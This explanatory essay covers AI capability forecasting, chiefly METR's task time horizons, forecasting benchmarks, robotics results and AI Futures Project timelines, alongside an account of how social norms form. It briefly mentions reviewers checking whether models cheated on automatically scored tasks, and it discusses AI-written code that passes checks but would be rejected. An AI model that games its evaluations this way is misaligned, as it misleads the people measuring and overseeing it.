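# How fast cognitive and physical capabilities could advance, and whether social norms would shift in response

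## What is being forecast, and what a norm is

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will do some kind of work at least as well as people. Researchers and companies give dates from next year to late in the century, and some people add "possibly never". A further question is whether people's ideas of proper behaviour would change along with the machines, and how quickly. Such ideas include whether a student may hand in an essay that a program drafted, or how old a child should be before going somewhere alone.

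Capability means what a system can do when given a task, whether or not anyone uses it. Cognitive capability covers tasks that don't require a body, such as writing software, proving theorems or giving advice. Physical capability covers tasks that a system does by moving itself or other objects. The two overlap somewhat, since a robot that returns a serve has to see the ball and choose a shot before it swings. But the difference matters in practice, because a robot that folds shirts needs motors that a program giving good legal advice doesn't.

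Cognitive capability also has several dimensions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides it into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning, learning and social cognition. The paper proposes giving an AI system and a large sample of people the same tests in each faculty, then calculating the percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile of ten percentages. For example, a system might beat 99% of the sample at reasoning but 30% at learning.

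### "Human-level" at what, and next to whom

Human-level means as good as a stated group of people at a stated set of tasks. Superhuman means better than the best people at a stated set of tasks. These terms mean little if the group or the tasks are left out, as they often are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) traces many contradictory headlines to this omission. Results that seem to conflict can both be right because they cover different tasks. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70% and leading models 85–88%, but in some tests where AI has to carry out a job in several steps, the best systems reach only 50–70% of human performance.

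Predicting world events is a good example of a cognitive capability because the answers don't exist yet, so no system can have memorised them. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of this skill, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year as models overtook it. Whether AI was human-level at forecasting in October 2025 therefore depends on the comparison group, since the best model was more accurate than the public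 but less accurate than superforecasters.

By July 2026, the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters had closed or nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has a stake in the answer, but its objection is fair, and the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. This weakness casts more doubt on exact parity than on the trend.

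Forecasting accuracy depends as much on the kind of question as on the kind of person making the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, rates AI as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Experts consulted for the article still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a particular party's victory would change the chance of a market crash.

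The physical example is Ace, a table tennis robot built by the electronics company Sony. In April 2025 it played five elite amateurs and two professionals, and according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) it beat three of the amateurs and lost to both professionals. A year later it was much stronger. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists wins over seven professionals between February and April 2026, including Miu Hirano, once fifth in the women's world ranking. But Ace lost every match to a man whose best ranking was 296th. Hirano guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men, whose serves and power are more likely to get through its defence. Its exact rank is uncertain because Sony ran more than half of the sessions internally, without outside umpires. Even so, whether Ace plays at professional level depends on which professionals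 it is compared with.

"Superhuman" has the same problem, mostly because it depends on how the task is defined. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, says in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that a superhuman table tennis machine is very easy to build, since it can suck in the ball and fire it back faster than anyone can return it. His team instead kept the robot's speed and reach close to those of a trained athlete, so that it would have to win through skill. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August 2026, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, and then crashed into a padded barrier. The robot was superhuman if the task was to cover 100 metres, but not if the task included stopping safely.

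### How to read a forecast

A forecast of when an event will happen is a spread of probability over many dates. A forecaster usually gives a small chance to each of the next few years, larger chances to some of the years after that, and some chance that the event never happens. The median forecast is the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too late as too early. For a group of forecasters, "median" can also mean the middle answer when all their answers are put in order.

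A worked case helps. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which broadly means AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. The panel's version was demanding: AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these answers for the median expert:

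- an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such AI exists
- if that happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065

The experts' dates for AGI apply only to the 80% of cases in which it happens before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% mark at 2050 and the 75% mark at 2065, so a straight line between them puts even odds at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than a reading that ignores the condition. This estimate is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

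The median also doesn't show how wide the spread is. Suppose two people both give 2050 as their median year for AGI. The first puts a 25% chance on it arriving before 2045 and 75% before 2055. The second puts 25% before 2030, which is about three years away, and 75% before 2090, which leaves a one in four chance that today's schoolchildren will be old or dead when it arrives. A government that believed the first forecast could take its time over new rules for schools and employment. One that believed the second would want some emergency plans now, but not too expensive ones, because the wait might be very long.

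Two people's forecasts can also have the same median and spread but refer to different events, if one means AI that beats most office workers and the other means AI that beats the best scientists. So a date for AGI is of little use without a definition of AGI.

### AI in December 2026

AI is now better than most people at mathematics and much software work, but much worse at handling objects. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Independent groups confirmed the proof by computer within a day, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has solved since September. In software, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model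 had a time horizon of about three hours in May, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. It is unclear how far these abilities carry over to other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) raises the possibility of models that settle the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Robots can dance and do backflips but have difficulty picking up a drinks can. In one set of household tasks that Understanding AI (2026) describes, a leading company's robot succeeded 52% of the time and mostly took four to ten times as long as a person.

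### What makes something a social norm

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to follow it too. Philosophers call the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. In the account developed by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people want to comply only if they hold both beliefs. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates norms from moral rules by the excuses that people accept. Saying that nobody else pays is a reasonable defence for skipping one's dues, but a soldier can't defend murder by saying that the other soldiers did it too.

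A habit lacks this dependence on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but not because others do. A state writes down a law, says whom it binds and sets the penalty, whereas norms mostly have no author or starting date, and people enforce them with praise, gossip, ridicule and exclusion. A private attitude is what a person thinks is right, or would be willing to do, leaving aside what anyone else thinks.

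Laws, private attitudes, habits and norms can point in different directions. In a 1972 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. In an invented extension of this example, the city bans landlords from turning couples away for being unmarried, and most landlords find tenants through an agent who happens to send married families, which the landlords have never thought about. The law and the landlords' private attitudes both favor accepting unmarried couples, but the habit of using the agent produces married tenants. If landlords also believe that other landlords would disapprove of anyone who rented to an unmarried couple, there is a norm of refusing, even though none of them personally wants it.

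The 1972 question covered only people's beliefs about what others do, which is half of what a norm needs; the disapproval in the example is invented. The general pattern is common enough to have a name, pluralistic ignorance, and it makes norms hard to measure. Someone who counted tenancies in that city would conclude that landlords disliked unmarried couples. An opinion poll would show that they didn't mind, but it would not detect the norm. To find it, one has to ask people what they think others do and what they think others would say. Bicchieri notes that people's beliefs about what their group approves of predict their behavior fairly reliably, even when they privately disagree, whereas their own moral beliefs often do not.

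### Two kinds of developmental norm

The word "norm" is also used in two senses for children and adolescents. A developmental norm can be the age at which most people gain an ability, such as walking or reading a page aloud, which researchers find by testing children. It can also be the age at which society expects or permits someone to do something, such as stay home alone, hold a job, or drive. Some of these ages are set by law, and some are social norms in the full sense, which parents follow because of what they think other parents would say.

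Both senses appear in writing about AI, often without a label. Understanding AI uses the age at which children can do a set of robot tasks when it calls them trivial for an eight-year-old. Burnell and colleagues use adults with at least an upper secondary education as their human comparison group, partly because many of the abilities that matter in real work develop fully only in adulthood. The legal driving age is a norm in the other sense. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then the head of Google's self-driving car project, told an audience that his 11-year-old son would be able to get a licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't. Had they succeeded, the age at which people typically learn to drive might have risen or become meaningless without any change in the legal age.

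### From capability to norms

When Urmson's son reached licence age around 2020, nearly all cars still had human drivers. By September 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, ran robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving car. The technology worked, at least in the places Waymo had chosen, but most people had never ridden in a robotaxi.

Deployment, the spread of a working system into ordinary use, comes between capability and norms because people follow norms based on what they believe others do. A street full of driverless cars changes those beliefs in a way that a laboratory result alone does not. So usually a system first becomes able to do something, then many people use it, and then people start to expect each other to use it, or to disapprove of its use. Each step has its own speed and its own measure: test results for capability, counts of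 users for deployment, and questions about what people expect of each other for norms. The middle step alone can be slow. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Understanding AI quotes, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology get from a laboratory demonstration into a deployed robot in under ten years.

The order isn't strict. A norm rests on beliefs about other people's behaviour, and those beliefs can be wrong, so heavy news coverage could convince people that "everyone" uses a tool which few of them have tried. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. Robotaxi companies have met legal pushback in places where their cars were ready to run, and informal disapproval can hold back a technology without any law. Suppose the doctors in a hospital believe that their colleagues would think less of anyone who consulted a diagnostic program. The program could go unused even if it were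 more accurate than all of them and each doctor, like the landlords, would privately be glad to try it.

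## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

Most AI tests are poor tools for forecasting because models' scores eventually approach the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history to astronomy. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but scores then levelled off at around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers wrote harder tests, but nobody can say how much harder they are, so a trend in the old scores can't be extended to the new ones.

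METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, got around this problem in March 2025 by measuring the difficulty of every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. One chart can then cover both GPT-2, which could complete two-second tasks in 2019, and recent models that can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or two.

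### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI, and are asked to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. For tasks without a reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. The shortest tasks take about a second. One task, which took people about eight hours, was to speed up a program for testing trades by writing custom code for graphics chips.

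AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the model cheated. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

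p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. METR chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, it is 15 minutes.

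The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a failed task again would therefore often not have helped.

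### How fast the horizon has grown

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the times for the rest are estimates.

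Over the whole period, the doubling time was the same as before, at 196 days, although this figure uses the old measurements for models from before 2023. Starting the trend line in 2023 gives 131 days, a little over four months, and starting it in 2024 gives 89 days, about three months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

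Some of the speed-up comes from the change in the task set. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Other evidence does point to acceleration, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests four measures of progress and finds strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of them: METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, and an index of mathematics tests. The speed-up seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The faster pace may not last, however. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but expects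 it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can't keep doing so at that rate once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

### Where the test runs out

The ranges around the estimates have widened as the models have improved.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
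|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The top of the range is less than three times the bottom for o3, but 13 times the bottom for Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it passes to estimate its horizon precisely. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the set, none of which takes a person more than about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours.

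The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

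METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged test as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost everything in it. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Press and social media reports gave the model's 50% horizon as 16 hours, which is best read as "16 hours or more". Its 80% horizon is only a few hours, well within the range that the tasks cover. Higher figures for later models are mostly extrapolations. For example, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours used an Anthropic capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

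Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many qualified people would have to leave their jobs first. METR has also tried other approaches, such as the MirrorCode benchmark. In early results METR published in April 2026, AI agents completed MirrorCode coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. This is evidence that AI can complete some very long tasks, but rebuilding an existing program is an unusually clearly specified task, because the original shows exactly what the copy should do.

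AI looks weaker on METR's other new measure, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes this as the budget at which a person and an AI agent deliver the same improvement. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value than people only at budgets below about $3,300, and some models were not better value at any budget.

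### From 16 hours to a working year

The usual way to get a date from the chart is to choose a task length that seems important and count the doublings needed to reach it. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon must double about seven times (a factor of 128) to reach it. Counting from May 2026, seven doublings at seven months each take 49 months and end in June 2030. At four months each, they take 28 months and end in September 2028. At the 89-day rate, they end in early 2028.

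The forecast depends much more on the doubling rate than on the starting point. If the true horizon in May was only eight hours, one extra doubling is needed, which delays the forecast date by four to seven months, whereas the choice between the two rates moves it by 21 months.

But a 2,000-hour horizon would mean only that a model succeeds half the time on self-contained software projects that take a skilled newcomer a year, not that it can do human-level work in general. The professionals METR timed had never seen the code before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who knew the project would often be much faster. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, so its chart has no human success rate to compare with the model's 50%.

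Other kinds of work could lag far behind software. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even if horizons in another field grow as fast as in software, each tenfold gap delays that field by about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. A field where a model's horizon is a hundredth of its software horizon would therefore reach the 2,000-hour mark about four years after software at the slower rate.

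But a year may be too high a bar. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that most jobs need little planning or execution beyond a month. A month of work is about 160 hours, only 3.3 doublings from 16 hours. The original study forecast that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real software work. Many readers dropped the condition and took the study to mean AGI in five years. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research also use time horizons as an input, so they depend on the same condition.

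### Objections to the tasks and the timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin mainly questions whether the results carry over to real work. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and rarely penalize a single mistake. They involve no other people or agents, and the task environment changes little unless the AI changes it. METR acknowledges this. In the original study, it gave tasks a "messiness" score out of 16 for features that make real work harder. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

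The models in that study are now old, so the 30% is weak evidence about current ones. METR's better defence is that the trend was similar on messier and tidier tasks. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while the original study estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The similar trends are therefore evidence about the tidier half of the scale, and most professional work probably falls in the messier half.

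Newer work by METR suggests that automatic scoring overstates how often AI models produce usable work. METR's *Notes* report that in March 2026 it examined AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. If the same were true of the time-horizon tasks, a 50% success rate would mean usable work only about a quarter of the time.

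Witkin also objects to the measurements of how long the tasks take humans. In its main collection, the original study timed only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

This criticism is fair for the individual numbers but matters less for the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be doubled too, so the forecast would slip by one doubling but the doubling time wouldn't change. An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would make the trend too steep, and there are signs of one. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that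 much noise, the tasks that look longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated the most. One correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Even a 60% reduction is only 1.3 doublings, or about nine months at the slower rate.

A third complaint is that models may have seen some of the answers in training, since roughly one in three tasks in the collection that supplied most of the original test have public solutions. METR recalculated the horizons for the current test using only its private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

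### Half the time is a low bar

The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a different objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that the main problem with current AI is unreliability, and that a chart of 50% success can't show whether AI is getting more reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested the model, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's formula, fitted to those two numbers, gives a β of about 0.58 and implies a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and seven seconds at 99%.

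The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve is least trustworthy at that end. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. It expects the 99% trend to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, which have been similar to each other, but recent results cast some doubt on that assumption. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noted that the newest models' 80% horizons were close to the older, straighter trend, while their 50% horizons had jumped above it.

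How much it matters that the bar is only 50% success depends on how quickly someone can check the work. A programmer who can test an AI's code in five minutes gains a lot from a system that gets a day's work right half the time. A hospital gains nothing from such a system if it can't tell a good treatment plan from a bad one until the patient gets worse.

Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software, which METR accepts, and that exponential growth rarely continues for long. A baby doubles its weight in its first few months but doesn't keep doubling at that rate. METR replies that it has seen no slowdown so far, and that fitting a curve that levels off to data that hasn't yet done so gives widely varying ceilings. Both points are correct, so the chart can't show when growth will stop. The 28-month forecast needs the faster trend to hold for seven more doublings, which is a strong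 assumption because METR has observed that trend only since 2023.

### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

The best check on the chart is data from real work, and two companies have published some since September 2026. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own research. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. Naam compares them with horizons of several hours, calculated by using a general capability index to extend METR's results to newer models. These extrapolated horizons are 41 times as long as the real-work estimate for Google and 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI.

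Part of this gap was expected. Naam notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Naam's comparison also uses an extrapolated horizon. The longest horizon that Naam reads off METR's own chart at 80% success is four hours, for Mythos, which is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But that figure understates the gap, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October. The true gap is probably between 15-fold and 33-fold, which is still too large to treat a benchmark hour as an hour of real research.

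The company data also have limitations. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, and the task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

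The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate at finishing tasks on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks and 43% on building research infrastructure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

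These percentages also allow a rough check of the growth rate. If METR's formula applies and the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled in about five months, which is within the range of METR's own estimates. A working year is almost ten doublings from 2.2 hours, so at that rate the horizon would reach it in late 2030. At 50% success, real research thus gives a much lower starting point than the benchmark but a similar date to METR's slower trend.

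The same curves show much slower growth at 80% success. The horizon rises from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, a doubling time of roughly 19 months. At that rate, it would take 20 years to reach a working year. Naam also finds slow growth at 80% in OpenAI's figures from June to October. The 20-year figure is very uncertain because it is based on only four percentages over seven months and extends the curves to tasks far shorter than those used to fit them. But if the pattern holds, AI will be able to finish some very long projects many years before anyone can rely on it to finish most of them.

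## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

AI can write code and run experiments, so better AI could do more of the research that produces better AI, and each improvement would arrive sooner than the last. The strong form of this feedback is called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. It is the main reason some forecasters now expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. Forecasters who only extend past trends could miss this acceleration, because they assume that research will continue to speed up or slow down as it has before.

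### When the feedback accelerates

In its simplest form, the argument multiplies two quantities:

g = R × P

Here g is the pace of progress, measured in doublings of software quality per year. One doubling means getting the same result from half the computing power. R is the amount of research that people and machines do, and P is the progress per unit of research. P falls as software improves, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

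If only people do the research, a company has to keep adding researchers and computers to keep software quality growing at a steady rate (g). For example, if research productivity (P) halves each time software quality doubles, the company must double its research input (R) every year to double software quality every year.

Once AI does the research, R rises with the quality of the software. Say that each doubling of quality multiplies R by 2^a and divides P by 2^b. Each doubling then changes the pace by a factor of 2^(a − b). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

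| Example values | Length of successive doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months | accelerates |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 months | holds steady |
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 months | fades |

With the accelerating values, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 41 months. No real process does that, so some limit outside the formula has to slow the doublings before then.

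Nobody knows a or b precisely, but the need for experiments lowers a. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so R is the square root of their product. If AI labour doubles along with software quality while the number of computers stays the same, R grows only by a factor of the square root of two. a is therefore 0.5, and progress accelerates only if b is below 0.5.

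In practice, companies buy more computers every year, which raises R from outside the loop and can keep progress steady even when b is larger than a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the pace would settle at twice what the same growth in outside inputs would support without the feedback. So if a company's progress doubles in speed, that could be the start of an explosion or the climb to a faster but steady pace.

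### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion. In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI gradually takes over research at a leading company.

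In the first stage, AI automates coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Faster coding helps only up to a point, because the company has computing power for a limited number of experiments. The second stage automates "research taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth testing, so each experiment yields more progress. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

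In the third stage, AI does both the coding and the judging, and the feedback loop runs largely without people. Whether progress accelerates again depends on whether research input grows fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. This stage leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this definition when it gives dates for AGI, and none of its milestones requires a robot.

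The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029.

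### How the dates moved before November

*AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI went from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected press reports that had treated this scenario as a median forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, but Lifland chose a later date to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed.

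| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model's dates for full coding automation were about three years later than the old model's, mostly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

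In April 2026 the forecast dates moved back towards the present. METR had revised its test, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a measurement. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

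The August update barely changed the forecast dates. According to a later note in Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress by then was about 75% of the scenario's pace, up from an estimate of 65% in February. In November, all the authors moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, citing one report as the biggest reason.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

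From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's list of what they saw, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key people. Anthropic refused a few requests.

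METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

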